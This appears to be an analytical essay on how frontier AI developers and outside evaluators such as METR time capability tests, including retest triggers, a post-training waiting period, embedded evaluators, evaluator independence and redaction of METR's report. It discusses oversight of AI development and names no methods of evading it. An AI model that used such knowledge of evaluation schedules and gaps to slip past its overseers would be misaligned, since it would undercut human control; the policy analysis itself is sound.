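A developer can allow for old evidence by acting well before an AI model becomes dangerous. If its measurements are four months old when it uses them and capability doubles every four months, the developer has to act when measured capability reaches half the dangerous level. If capability starts doubling every two months, it has to act at a quarter of that level. A fixed safety margin therefore gives less protection when progress speeds up.

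Anthropic's threshold for faster research was meant as an early warning, and it seems to have left a useful margin. METR agreed with Anthropic that July's AI models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Noticing a few months late therefore did not make those models dangerous. But the margin helps only if Anthropic uses the extra time. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications".

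Developers also need a rule for when to test again. If they retest every six months and the pace of progress doubles, each interval covers as much progress as a year did before. They could instead retest whenever an index such as the ECI has risen by what used to be three months of progress. At twice the pace, that means a new test every six or seven weeks, so the test has to take much less time than METR's 11 weeks. A new harness should also trigger a retest, because it can raise an AI model's abilities without further training.

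Testing at public release is too late for some risks. Models 2, 3 and 4 helped Anthropic's staff with their research before public release. Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law requiring risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier AI model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could stop them if the risks were too high, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

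The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after training, during which staff may not use a new frontier AI model to develop stronger ones. Safety research is exempt. Two weeks is roughly the minimum METR needs to measure a time horizon, so evaluators could run automated tests in that time. They could not repeat the interviews and data analysis of METR's study, or watch people use the model to find out how much it speeds up research.

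Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company first wants better protection against theft and better alignment with human values. Six weeks is just over half the length of METR's study, but it is a substantial delay for a company whose American rivals are often only a few months behind. For this reason, Amodei wants governments to set the pace for the whole industry.

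Embedded evaluators could make better use of such delays. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give people from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and follow measures such as the share of research done by AI. Amodei says this work has begun. Evaluators who already know the data don't have to negotiate access and learn the company's methods again for every new model.

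Evaluators may also become dependent on the companies they evaluate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that the companies it evaluates give it access to AI models and free use of them. A company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could make that access harder to get. Using several evaluators reduces the risk somewhat, and a legal right of access would reduce it more.

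Giving evaluators more access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material, but it says the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing the details would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster.

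His argument is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold every forecast of the pace of progress. Zvi supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Officials who read it in confidence could check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's rivals a guide to faster AI research.
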